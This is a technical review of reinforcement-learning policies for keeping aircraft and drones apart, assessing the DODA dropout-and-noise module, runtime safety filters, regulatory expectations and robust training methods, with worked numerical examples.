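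| One noisy copy without a vote | Whether noise helps by itself |
| Clipping without noise | Whether the policy benefits from inputs that stay in the trained range |
| A vote among five separately trained policies | Whether dropout is better or worse than a real ensemble |
| Policies trained in C and D | How many of the losses in these sectors were avoidable |

The greedy baseline is the most important of these. If it scored about 28 in sector B, the module would explain little of the gain. If it scored below 24.60, random choices would be helping the baseline, and tie-breaking would become a more plausible explanation.

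The last row matters because Brittain and colleagues suspect that some arrangements of aircraft make it impossible to keep them 3 miles apart. The combined module still lost almost five aircraft per run in D. Without a policy trained there, nobody can tell whether that is close to the best possible.

None of this would take much computing time. Brittain and colleagues' timings for long and short training differ by a factor of about eight per run, but even at the slower rate, training five policies for an ensemble would take about seven hours.

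### Was the network trained with dropout?

Guo and colleagues describe Monte-Carlo dropout as a method that begins with dropout during training. But they claim that DODA can be added to any trained network without further training. They write only that they added masks to two layers of D2MAV-A "to enable the dropout".

If the policy was trained with dropout, the tests provide no evidence that the module works on policies trained without it, so the claim that it works with any trained network would still need testing. If the policy was trained without dropout, the spread in outputs between passes has no Bayesian meaning, because the masks only disable random parts of the network.

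Such damage could have a systematic effect. At a dropout rate of 0.2, programs normally multiply the remaining units by 1.25 to keep the average signal the same. Guo and colleagues mention the masks but no such correction. Without it, two masked layers would shrink the scores for each action to roughly 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of their normal size. If holding speed scored 2 points higher than slowing down, the gap would shrink to 1.28, and the probability of holding speed would fall from 88% to 78%. A sampling policy would then act more randomly in every state, familiar or not.

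The description of the mask is also ambiguous. The mask consists of zeros and ones, "each with the same probability", which could mean that half the units are off, but the list of parameters gives a rate of 0.2.

### What does a disturbance of 0.1 mean?

Neither the DODA study nor the D2MAV-A study gives the ranges used for scaling, so readers can't convert the noise level of 0.1 into miles or degrees from the published papers. The inputs are also uncertain. In the original D2MAV-A, an aircraft's position consists of its distance to the sector exit and a route identifier. Guo and colleagues instead list "current location", which could mean map coordinates or the same pair of numbers. If the input still includes a route identifier, and four routes are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the noise can produce a value equivalent to route 2.3, which doesn't exist.

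A later study of drone separation, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (2026), sets error limits of 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 m/s for speed and 5° for heading, based on reported errors of satellite navigation in cities. The drones detect each other within 500 metres and fly at 7.5 to 36 m/s. As fractions of the detection range, the speed range and a full circle, the limits are 0.12, 0.07 and 0.014. DODA's noise level of 0.1 would therefore be about right for these drones' position, somewhat too large for their speed and seven times too large for their heading.

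The realism of DODA's noise matters more for future use than for the existing scores. An operator protecting an airliner against a known sensor error would have to choose the noise again, and the published tests don't show how the scores change with that choice.

### How many runs do the averages cover?

Eight of the 24 averages that Guo and colleagues report can't come from 50 runs. They are the five mentioned earlier, at the usual density, and three from heavier and lighter traffic (27.83, 20.87 and 26.17).

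Excluding two perfect scores of 30.00, 13 of the other 22 averages are multiples of 0.2, such as 28.60 and 24.40. With 50 runs per average, chance would produce about two such multiples, or about four if aircraft always lose separation in pairs. If losses come in pairs, every average over ten runs would be a multiple of 0.2, so some of the scores may come from far fewer than 50 runs. The worst-case scores in the 2023 stress tests show the same pattern. This is only an inference from rounded figures, and checking the run records could easily show it to be wrong.

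The number of runs matters because Guo and colleagues give no error bars. As a rough substitute, we can use the D2MAV-A tests, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.14 for a nearly perfect policy and about 3 for random actions. Taking 3 as a cautious value, two averages must differ by about 1.2 aircraft to be distinguishable at 95% confidence if each covers 50 runs, or by about 2.6 if each covers ten.

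Of the nine comparisons between the combined module and the baseline (three sectors at three densities), seven pass the test if each average covers 50 runs, and five pass if each covers ten. The gains in light traffic in sectors B and D, 0.43 and 0.63 aircraft, are too small to pass in either case. The gain of 10.4 aircraft in heavy traffic in sector C is far too large to be luck. The module therefore very likely helped this policy in at least some of these conditions.

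The differences between versions of the module are less certain. The combined module scored below the better of its two parts by 1.00 in B, 0.19 in C and 1.15 in D. None of these differences is clear even with 50 runs, so the combination may be as good as its parts. Guo and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which part was better.

A perfect score also doesn't rule out losses of separation. If dropout's 30.00 in sector C means no loss in 50 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 6% of runs, at 95% confidence. With only ten runs, it could be as high as 26%. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 contains a loss would take about 30,000 runs without any, or between one and eleven hours of simulation by the D2MAV-A timings.

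### One policy and three sectors

More runs would reduce the noise in these averages but would not show whether the results hold for other policies. Guo and colleagues seem to have tested a single trained network. Another network could be nearly perfect in sector A and still make fewer of the narrow mistakes that a vote removes. Training ten policies in A and comparing each with and without the module would be a stronger test.

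Guo and colleagues write that they "tune and select" the module's important parameters, but they don't say in which sector. If they chose the dropout rate and noise level by looking at scores in B, C and D, they tuned the module to those sectors, even though the policy had never seen them. The scores would then somewhat overstate how well the module would do in another new sector. Tuning on one new layout and testing on others would avoid this problem.

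### What the scores leave out

Guo and colleagues give no score for sector A with the module switched on. This is a serious gap because DODA can't detect that an aircraft has entered an unfamiliar sector, so someone would have to decide when to switch it on, or leave it on everywhere.

In sector A, about one aircraft in 3,000 loses separation under D2MAV-A alone. If the module's random choices made one pair of aircraft lose separation every 20 runs, the average score would still look excellent at 29.9, but losses would be ten times as common as without the module.

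The results also omit the number of speed changes, which the D2MAV-A study reported. Aircraft using DODA might stay apart by changing speed much more often, which would burn fuel and annoy passengers and pilots. Or the vote might suppress unnecessary changes and make flights smoother.

Later work in this field uses more measures. Aziz and Wei evaluated their policies over 1,000 runs in three unseen sectors. They measured near mid-air collisions, how long aircraft spent in loss of separation, and how much of the time they flew within 10 knots of their desired speed. Such measures could distinguish a brief approach to 2.9 miles from a long one at half a mile, and show how much the added safety kept aircraft from their desired speed.

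No independent replication of DODA seems to have been published. In their 2023 paper on stress tests, Guo and colleagues mention DODA only in a list of earlier work on learned separation, and they attacked the DD-MARL policy without the module. Adding DODA to the tested aircraft would have been a natural way to test the module. The abstract of Guo's dissertation, *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*, repeats the explanation that DODA works by mitigating model and state uncertainty.

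### The case for a stopgap

Guo and colleagues propose the module only as a temporary aid, and the reason for its gains matters less for that use. Its average was better than the baseline's in all nine comparisons, so an operator who must use an old policy in a new sector would have some reason to switch it on.

The same operator could also try greedy actions, which would be even simpler, and nobody has published that comparison for D2MAV-A.

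Adapting the policy while the module is active would cause a problem for PPO, which compares the new probability of each action with its probability under the policy that collected the data. Suppose D2MAV-A gives slowing down a probability of 30% and holding speed 70%. Even without noise in the inputs, a majority vote of five would slow the aircraft down only 16% of the time. If PPO still used 30% as the old probability, its updates would be based on the wrong number. The operator could avoid this by retraining in a simulator without the module, while keeping the module active in real traffic.

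Retraining is fast, but checking and approving the new policy would probably take much longer. This delay makes a stopgap more useful, though the stopgap would also need approval.

### What aviation regulators ask for

DODA was a research proposal, and most requirements for learned systems in aviation came after it. Those requirements are still useful for judging how far its evidence is from what an approval would need.

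The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set out its expectations in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. In it, EASA suggests questions that authorities should ask applicants. The table compares some of these questions with DODA's tests.

| What EASA asks about | What the DODA tests offer |
|---|---|
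| The limits of the intended operational domain | Scores for three new layouts and three densities, with no stated limits |
| Evidence from normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions | Ordinary traffic in which every aircraft has the policy and accurate data |
| Generalisation and robustness | Better averages in three sectors, but no test with faulty data |
| Detection of unexpected behaviour during use | Votes that could reveal disagreement, but no alarm |
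| Alerts, explanations and override for people | None, and some commands depend on chance |

EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the reliance on the system. If DODA only advised a controller who checked every speed change, it would need less evidence than if it flew the aircraft by itself. In all the published tests, it acted without a person, which corresponds to Level 3, the highest of EASA's four levels of automation (0 to 3).

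Average scores alone would not be enough at that level. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that EASA's guidance calls for quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data, and for evidence that it behaves stably across its whole operational domain. Statistical testing alone can't provide either, because no finite set of tests can cover every possible input. One response is formal verification, in which a program proves that a network has a certain property for all inputs in a given range. The program Reluplex proved ten such properties for early networks of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones.

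DODA would make such proofs harder. Two layers of 256 units allow about $10^{154}$ possible masks, and the program would have to cover the noise as well. An engineer could instead draw five masks and five noise patterns once and reuse them for every decision. The module would then be a fixed function, though much larger than the original network. The same traffic would always lead to the same command, which would also help controllers. But if DODA's gains come from random tie-breaking, fixing the random choices could remove those gains unless each aircraft had its own masks and noise patterns.

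Regulators are still working out the rules for reinforcement learning. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA plans to extend it to reinforcement learning later. A policy like D2MAV-A is outside the proposal because it uses reinforcement learning and because it flies without human oversight, which puts it above Level 2.

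ED-324, the technical standard for certifying AI in aircraft and ground systems, isn't finished either. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, lists it as under development in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the page of EUROCAE's working group for it, *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026 as the target date. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* starts from the view that existing certification specifications don't cover machine learning adequately.

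An American project that ran from 2021 to 2024 reached similar conclusions. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), calls for new standards specific to AI and better ways to manage uncertainty in learned models. The project also assessed run-time assurance, in which a separate component monitors a learned system during use and can take over from it.

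## Is it better to correct what the policy sees or to override what it does?

DODA disturbs the policy's inputs at random and never overrules the resulting vote. If engineers know how wrong the position data can be, a filter could use that knowledge to correct the inputs or to block unsafe actions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared these two options on one drone policy without retraining it. When satellite navigation gave wrong positions, correcting the inputs prevented about 90% of near mid-air collisions, while blocking actions made no measurable difference.

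This result depends on which filters are used and on the kind of error. Action filters that look further ahead have prevented every collision in simulated road traffic. Correcting positions does not help when the position data are accurate and only the routes are new.

### Finding the most dangerous traffic state

Zongo and Wei trained their policy with PPO and accurate positions. Once per second, it makes a drone slow down by 2.57 m/s, hold its speed or speed up by the same amount. In the tests, the policy receives an observation $o$ that lies between the true state $s$ and a false state $\xi$:

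$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi.$$

The false state can differ from the truth by up to 60 metres along each map axis and 2 m/s in speed. $R$ sets how much of this error reaches the policy, so at $R = 0.7$ the limits are 42 metres and 1.4 m/s. Headings stay correct, because Zongo and Wei assume they come from a compass and inertial sensors.

$R$ is unknown while a filter is operating, so an engineer has to choose an assumed level, $R_{max}$. If $R_{max}$ is high enough, the true state must lie in a box around the observation. Both filters first search for the most dangerous state in that box.

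Suppose a drone at 25 m/s follows another at 20 m/s, and the reported gap is 230 metres. With $R_{max} = 0.7$, each drone could be 42 metres closer to the other than reported, so the real gap could be only 146 metres. Each speed could also be wrong by 1.4 m/s, so the gap could be closing at 7.8 m/s instead of 5.

The published formula moves both drones by the full 42 metres along each map axis, which can overshoot. If an intruder's reported position is 150 metres east and 20 metres north, the formula moves it to 66 metres east and 64 metres south, a distance of 92 metres, although the most dangerous position in the box is 66 metres due east. The formula also covers only one pair of drones. With one intruder ahead and another behind, the ownship would have to move in both directions at once, and Zongo and Wei don't explain how the filter handles this.

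### Blocking actions with a control barrier function

A *control barrier function* gives each traffic state a safety margin $h$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Zongo and Wei use

$$h(s) = \|r\|^2 - D^2 + \alpha\, r^{\top} v_{rel},$$

where $r$ is the position of one drone relative to the other, $v_{rel}$ is their relative velocity and $D$ is the required distance of 100 metres. The last term is negative when the drones are approaching each other, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. If two drones on one route close at 5 m/s, the margin reaches zero at 103 metres for $\alpha = 1$ second and at 162 metres for $\alpha = 20$.

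The filter allows an action only if the predicted margin one second later satisfies

$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_k).$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the margin can lose at most a fifth of its value per second. A positive margin therefore stays positive as long as some action always meets the condition and the predictions are right. Control engineers call this property *forward invariance*, which means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

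In the example, the worst-case margin is 5,622 with $\alpha = 5$, so an action has to leave at least 4,498.

| Action | Predicted gap | Predicted margin | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 140.8 m | 6,135 | Yes |
| Hold | 138.2 m | 3,709 | No |
| Speed up | 135.6 m | 1,363 | No |

The filter replaces a forbidden action with the closest allowed one, so if the policy chose to hold speed, the drone would slow down instead. The same rule would allow all three actions if it were applied to the uncorrected gap of 230 metres.

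The observation filter gives the policy the corrected gap of 146 metres and the higher closing speed, and the drone takes whatever action the policy then chooses. Either filter might slow the drone down in this case, but with the action filter, the policy still receives the false gap of 230 metres, and will do so again a second later.

### Results in simulation

The tests ran each setting for 100 episodes in BlueSky, with about 65 delivery drones per episode on crossing and merging routes roughly 10 kilometres long. An NMAC here means two drones within 100 metres of each other. The false state always made the traffic look safer, with larger gaps and slower closing speeds.

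The table gives NMACs per episode for the unfiltered policy and for the observation filter with $R_{max} = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 5$.

| Real error level $R$ | Unfiltered | Corrected observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation also rose from 250 to 375 metres. With the action filter, neither measure differed statistically significantly from the unfiltered policy's at any assumed error level from 0.1 to 1.0.

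The action filter's performance depended on $\alpha$. With $R_{max} = 0.7$, its NMAC rate was moderate at $\alpha = 1$, close to the unfiltered rate at $\alpha = 10$, and higher than the unfiltered rate at $\alpha = 20$. A better-tuned barrier might therefore have had some benefit. The observation filter performed about equally well at all four values of $\alpha$ tested, because the shift in position has much more effect than the small change in speed.

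The increase from 0.02 to 0.08 without any error means about eight NMACs in 100 episodes instead of two. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time, so the harm is plausible but not certain. If these averages are right, an operator who leaves the filter on gets 0.06 more NMACs per episode when the data are accurate and 0.17 fewer when $R = 0.25$. The filter would then reduce NMACs overall only if more than about 26% of episodes had errors of that size.

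### What the correction assumes about the error

The correction suits this test unusually well because the simulated attack always makes gaps look larger and the filter always shrinks them. If the two error levels match, the filter roughly restores the true positions. In the example, a true gap of 146 metres appears as 230 metres, and the filter reduces it back to 146.

The filter would worsen an error in the other direction. If a true gap of 230 metres appeared as 146, the filter would show the policy 62 metres. Zongo and Wei argue that their attack also covers less harmful errors. But the attack tests can't show how the filter handles errors that already make traffic look more dangerous than it is. The result at $R = 0$ suggests that unnecessary correction can cause NMACs, possibly because a drone that slows down for a nonexistent conflict gets in the way of the drone behind it.

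An earlier experiment also shows that making traffic look worse can be dangerous. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) mainly studied training against corrupted positions, but they also designed an attack that moves each input in the direction that lowers the network's estimate of future reward, which usually means making the traffic look more dangerous. When this attack altered 95% of observations, an ordinary policy had about 18 NMACs per episode. This number can't be compared with the 0.67 in the table, because the attack also changed headings and worked differently from the later one.

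$R_{max}$ can therefore be set too low or too high. At 0.1, the correction was too small, and NMACs remained frequent once the real error level reached 0.25. At 1.0, the correction caused false alarms when the real errors were small. Zongo and Wei suggest values of 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs, but a drone flies through both. They also expect the filter to slow flights and reduce traffic flow, but did not measure by how much.

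Assuming that headings are correct is another weakness. An attacker who could change them might make a head-on encounter look like a crossing, and the filter would correct the distance but not the heading.

### Why did blocking actions fail?

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to planning. Their barrier checks only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that work over a whole encounter. The action filter can interrupt such a sequence, but the observation filter lets the policy carry it out with corrected data.

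This could happen at a crossing. Suppose the ownship is travelling at 25 m/s, 175 metres from a right-angle crossing, and an intruder is 325 metres from it on the other route, travelling at a steady 20 m/s. Suppose also that all positions are accurate and $\alpha$ is 5. The margin is 71,875, so an allowed action must leave a margin of at least 57,500.

| Action | Margin after one second | Allowed? | Closest approach at the new speed |
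|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 58,692 | Yes | 126 m |
| Hold | 56,275 | No | 144 m |
| Speed up | 53,937 | No | 160 m |

The best plan is to cross first, but the filter allows only slowing down, the action that brings the drones closest together. One second later, it again allows only slowing down, which reduces the closest approach to 107 metres. After that, no action meets the condition, so the filter picks the one that violates it least. That action is also to slow down, and it puts the drones on course to pass within 86 metres.

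This invented encounter shows that the explanation is possible, but it can't account for all the results. In the actual tests, there was almost always an allowed action. For $R_{max}$ up to 0.7, the filter changed relatively few of the policy's choices, so it can't have disrupted many manoeuvres. A simpler explanation is that the policy kept acting on false positions and the filter seldom overrode it. At $R_{max} = 1.0$, the filter overrode nearly every action when the real errors were small, so disruption is a more likely cause there.

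Barrier theory also predicts few NMACs among drones that start safely apart if an allowed action nearly always exists and the assumed error is large enough. NMACs still occurred, so the filter's predictions probably didn't match the simulation. One likely reason is that the filter predicts the intruder's path using a constant speed, but the intruder runs the same policy and may change speed too.

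Zongo and Wei did not test the action filter on a policy that already receives corrected observations. Such a test would show how much of the filter's failure came from the false inputs and how much from the barrier. They list three features that may have put the filter at a disadvantage: they designed the barrier by hand, the policy had trained without it, and the filter could correct the policy only by switching among three coarse actions.

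### Looking further than one second ahead

The main argument for action filters is that their guarantee holds even for a bad policy, as long as the barrier is valid. The observation filter is only as safe as the policy's response to the corrected state. Zongo and Wei accept that this difference may justify an action filter where certification requires proof.

Such a guarantee requires an allowed action to exist at every future step. The filter in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) ensures this by checking whether all vehicles could still brake to a stop along their routes without hitting anything. If they can, every vehicle has at least one safe option left. The filter then looks for the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps this option available.

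Xu and colleagues tested their filter on ten road-vehicle policies that still drove badly because they had trained only briefly. They ran each policy on the map it had trained on and on a map it had never seen, with 16 vehicles on a roundabout or 12 at an intersection.

| Filter | Collisions per km |
|---|---|
| None | 1.39 |
| Four one-step filters from earlier work | 0.25 to 1.22 |
| One-step version of the new filter | 0.61 |
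| New filter, looking ahead to a full stop | 0 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because their filters use the same vehicle shapes and differ only in how far ahead they look. Comparing them supports the view that a one-step rule does not look far enough ahead. But all collisions with the one-step filters followed a moment when no action met the condition, which almost never happened in Zongo and Wei's tests, so the two studies seem to show different failures.

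This evidence is relevant to new route layouts because it includes tests on unseen maps. Even Xu and colleagues' safest fully trained policies, which had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map they were trained on, had 0.59 on the other map without a filter. A filter that computes its output from the current map and positions doesn't need the policy to generalise.

Overriding actions also lets a vehicle keep training in its new surroundings without causing collisions. DODA would give PPO the wrong action probabilities during this training, as explained earlier. Xu and colleagues avoid this by recording the action the policy chose and treating the filter as part of the environment. They also give the policy a small penalty for each correction, so it learns to need fewer. After this training, collisions without the filter fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre.

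The guarantee requires every vehicle to cooperate and share accurate positions without delay, so it doesn't cover the errors Zongo and Wei studied. It also requires vehicles to be able to stop, which an airliner can't do in flight.

### Backup manoeuvres for aircraft

An aircraft needs a different fallback, such as a return to level flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used this idea on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The system predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now. For example, if recovering from a dive takes 300 metres of altitude, a diving aircraft 310 metres above its minimum altitude has only 10 metres to spare. As such a margin shrinks, the system gradually blends the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, and it takes over completely only if necessary.

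In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, acceleration and permitted area, even when the pilot tried to break them. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft. But these limits are fixed, and keeping aircraft apart is harder because other aircraft move and level flight may lead straight into one.

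Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, worked on this problem with drones and air taxis. For each relative position and velocity of two aircraft, they calculated whether any combination of manoeuvres could still keep the pair apart. A filter based on this calculation can guarantee safety for two aircraft, but with three its requirements can conflict, and there may be no manoeuvre that satisfies them all. For example, an aircraft may have to slow down to avoid the one ahead and speed up to avoid the one behind.

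Choi and colleagues therefore trained the policy to avoid getting close to several aircraft at once, and let the filter deal with the most urgent neighbour. In simulations with this combination, eight small drones had no near-collisions (distances below 0.5 metres). With a simpler barrier filter, 8.8% of the recorded data showed near-collisions, although that filter had worked perfectly with four drones.

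The air taxis were harder to protect because they couldn't fly slower than 60 knots. With a required distance of 1,500 feet (457 metres), near-collisions made up 0.021% of the data when eight taxis merged into one route and 0.056% when 16 flew on two crossing routes. A filter for D2MAV-A would have fewer ways to avoid a collision, because D2MAV-A can only change speed, while these taxis could also turn.

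### A separate worst case for each action

CARRL, described earlier, is a third way to use a known error limit. It looks for the worst state separately for each action, while Zongo and Wei's observation filter picks one dangerous state for all of them. If an aircraft has one neighbour ahead and one behind, the worst state for speeding up puts the one ahead closer, and the worst state for slowing down puts the one behind closer. A single corrected observation may not show both dangers. For policies like D2MAV-A that don't estimate a value for each action, Everett and colleagues propose comparing the lowest pre-softmax score the network could give each action.

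CARRL also needs a well-chosen limit on the error it assumes. In the pedestrian tests, the best assumed limit was close to the real one when an attacker chose the errors, but smaller when they were random, because random errors rarely reach the limit in the worst direction. When the assumed limit was far too large, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues suspect that extreme caution led it into states unlike those in its training, where its value estimates were unreliable. The observation filter has a similar weakness because it relies on the policy to respond sensibly to states the policy may rarely have seen.

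### Directed corrections and random noise

DODA's random noise and the worst-case correction can lead to opposite actions from the same data. Suppose a policy slows a drone down when the gap is below 170 metres. The true gap is 146 metres, but the data show 230. Adding random errors of up to 42 metres to each drone's position along the route would produce gaps between 146 and 314 metres, with only 4% below 170. A majority vote over five such noisy copies of the data would slow the drone down about once in 1,600 decisions, while the worst-case correction would slow it down every time.

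If the gap really is 230 metres, the vote almost always gives the right answer and the correction slows the drone down needlessly. The vote removes isolated mistakes. The correction deliberately shifts every input towards danger, so it helps when the data make traffic look safer than it is.

The two methods also address different changes. Guo and colleagues tested DODA on new route layouts, apparently with accurate positions. Zongo and Wei tested their filters on wrong positions and did not vary the route layout. Neither group compared random noise and voting against worst-case correction, so we can't tell from their results which works better for either problem.

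On a new layout with accurate data, the worst-case correction would make the policy react to conflicts earlier. That might help an aircraft that would otherwise slow down too late, but it could also make an aircraft give way when it should go first. Running the correction in Guo and colleagues' sectors B, C and D and running DODA on Zongo and Wei's drones would test both methods on both kinds of change.

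## Can more varied training replace a safety module?

DODA and the runtime filters leave the policy's weights unchanged, whereas varied training shapes them before the policy is used. A policy trained on many route layouts, traffic densities and sensor errors may encounter fewer unfamiliar situations in a new sector. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this works when the new conditions resemble those in training. None of them compares such a policy with a voting module like DODA.

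### Describing traffic without a map

Aziz and Wei (SESAR Innovation Days, 2025) developed a policy for air taxis and other aircraft that can hover. They changed the network's inputs, its training environment and how it processes intruders.

The network receives the ownship's speed and the difference between that speed and the desired speed. For each intruder, it also receives the distance, the direction relative to the ownship's heading, and the relative velocity. The relative velocity is split into a radial part $v_p$ along the line between the two aircraft and a tangential part $v_\psi$ perpendicular to it. The network receives no location, route number or distance to an intersection.

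Suppose the ownship flies north at 100 knots. An intruder is 6 miles east and 8 miles north of it, so 10 miles away, and flies west at 100 knots. The radial velocity is −140 knots, meaning that the aircraft are approaching, and the tangential velocity is 20 knots. If neither changes speed or course, their closest distance will be

$$d_{\min} = \frac{d\,|v_\psi|}{\sqrt{v_p^2+v_\psi^2}} = \frac{10 \times 20}{141} = 1.4 \text{ miles}.$$

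These numbers stay the same if the whole sector turns by any angle. The network doesn't need data on where the routes cross to assess an encounter, and it can't learn that aircraft at a certain place on the map should give way, which is one of the shortcuts that make policies overfit.

It also removes useful information, so an intruder about to turn at a waypoint looks the same as one that will fly straight.

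### Random crossings and a transformer

The training sector is a circle with a radius of about 30 nautical miles. In each run, the simulator draws two new routes, which can cross at any angle from 0° to 180°. It also varies the number of aircraft from 1 to 20, the time between them from 1 to 20 minutes, and their desired speeds from 60 to 120 knots. Every second, each aircraft can slow down by 5 knots, hold its speed or speed up by 5 knots. The reward is higher for flying near the desired speed when no conflict is ahead, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) subtracts 100 points. An NMAC here means that two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. Training covered about 75 days of simulated traffic.

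A *transformer encoder* replaces the attention network of D2MAV-A. It represents each intruder and the ownship as a vector called a token. Each layer updates every token with information from all the others, using 16 separate sets of attention weights. One set could give the most weight to the closest intruder and another to the fastest. The final version of the ownship's token determines the action.

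This design can reflect the number of intruders, unlike D2MAV-A's average over them, because the ownship's token also gives weight to itself. If all tokens score equally, one intruder gets half the weight and three intruders together get three quarters.

### Results on three new layouts

Aziz and Wei tested networks with one, two and three transformer layers, along with an attention-only baseline. The new layouts were:

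- three routes that merge at one point
- the same kind of merge, followed by a four-way intersection
- random routes, each with one bend at a random waypoint.

Each run rotated the two structured layouts by a random angle. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are less than 5 nautical miles apart, the default threshold. Time in loss of separation is the total across all pairs of aircraft, in seconds per run.

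| | Attention | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per run, published average | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| Pairs in an NMAC, new layouts only | 40 | 6 | 1 | about 160 |
| Loss of separation, merge | 225 s | 30 s | 273 s | 713 s |
| Loss of separation, merge and intersection | 556 s | 97 s | 462 s | 599 s |
| Loss of separation, random routes | 1,486 s | 1,569 s | 2,002 s | 1,654 s |
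| Time near desired speed, new layouts | 57% | 69% | 64% | 71% |

The published averages in the first row include the training layout, where the attention baseline did worst, with 0.081 NMACs per run. The second row excludes that layout. Its counts are inferred from the published means and standard deviations, which are consistent with 3,000 runs per layout (1,000 for each of three trained networks) and with counting two aircraft per event. On the new layouts alone, the baseline averages about 0.009 NMACs per run, a third of the published average.

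The one-layer network still had far fewer NMACs than the baseline, and in the two structured layouts it cut the time in loss of separation by more than 80%. The two-layer network had the fewest NMACs but spent more time in loss of separation than the baseline in two of the three layouts. The three-layer network had more NMACs than the baseline. Aziz and Wei suggest that deeper networks may need more training, or may learn to collect the speed reward in ways that reduce safety.

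On random routes, the one-layer network lost its advantage and spent slightly longer in loss of separation than the baseline at every traffic density, though the overall difference of 83 seconds could be chance. Aziz and Wei point out that speed changes alone may not resolve conflicts on such routes. Another possible reason is that the routes bend and the network has no information about where. The one-layer network did keep aircraft within 10 knots of their desired speed more often on these routes, 69% of the time compared with 53% for the baseline.

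The NMAC counts on random routes also need some caution, because removing aircraft from the simulation may have prevented some NMACs. The simulator could remove an aircraft that had lost separation and was able to stop, since some arrangements would otherwise have forced all aircraft to hover.

### What did the varied training contribute?

The experiments don't answer this question because they included no network trained on one fixed crossing and none that used the old map-based inputs. Aziz and Wei don't specify how they trained the attention baseline. If it had the same inputs and the same random crossings as the new networks, the comparison shows only the effect of the network design. In that case, the low NMAC counts of all but the three-layer network might come mostly from the inputs and the training. If the baseline kept its old inputs or its old training, the comparison mixes the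 effects of all three changes.

Transformers can compare intruders with each other, for example to detect that one is following close behind another. This is the main feature that separates them from simpler attention, but the version with the best overall results couldn't use it because it had only one layer. In a one-layer network, the ownship's token collects information from the intruders' tokens as they were before that layer, so the results of comparing intruders never reach the output. Aziz and Wei suspect that the multiple sets of weights and the ownship token explain the improvement, but they haven't tested this.

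The new layouts were also easier than the training sector in some respects. The one-layer network averaged 1,016 seconds in loss of separation in training, compared with 30 and 97 in the structured layouts. The two random routes in training can run almost head-on along the same line, where no speed change helps for long. Aircraft in training also had different desired speeds, while every aircraft in the structured layouts had a desired speed of 110 knots. The good results in the structured layouts show that training on hard two-route encounters carries over to orderly traffic on more routes.

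Airliners would gain less from this policy, because it can bring an aircraft to a complete stop before a crossing.

### Training against false positions

Random crossings prepare a policy for new geometry, but Zongo and colleagues trained one to handle inaccurate observations. They used small delivery drones on two fixed routes that cross and later merge. In training, each observation was accurate unless an adversary replaced it, which happened with probability $R$. The adversary could change each position, speed and heading by up to the error limits given earlier for these drones.

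Finding the most harmful change would normally take a search at every step. Zongo and colleagues avoid this by treating the critic's estimate of future reward, $V$, as a straight line over small distances. The most harmful observation is then

$$\Xi = S - \kappa \odot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla V(S)),$$

where $S$ is the true state, $\kappa$ contains the limits, and $\odot$ means multiplying input by input. The adversary moves every input by the full amount in whichever direction lowers the estimate.

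Suppose the estimate falls by 0.001 for each metre an intruder moves west and by 0.02 for each extra m/s of its speed. At its limits, the adversary reports the intruder 60 metres further west and 2 m/s faster, so the estimate falls by 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. If the slope of $V$ changes smoothly, the possible error of this linear approximation grows with the square of the limits, so halving the limits cuts the possible error to a quarter.

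An ordinary policy first learned with accurate data, and its critic then supplied the attacks for training a new policy. The new policy's training added two penalties to the usual PPO objective, one for acting differently on true and false observations and one for departing from the ordinary policy when the data were accurate.

With accurate data, the two policies were about equally safe. An NMAC here means a distance below 100 metres, and the results are averages over 100 runs:

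| | Ordinary training | Training with false positions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share of false observations with almost no NMACs | about 25% | about 35% |
| NMACs per run with 95% false observations | about 18 | about 5 |

So the near-zero collision rate at 35% corruption is a real gain, but the ordinary policy already reached 25%.

Both penalties were necessary. With only the penalty for acting differently on false data, NMACs were frequent even when all the data were accurate. A policy can satisfy that penalty by ignoring its inputs, but such a policy is useless. With only the penalty for departing from the ordinary policy, performance fell sharply once more than half of the observations were false.

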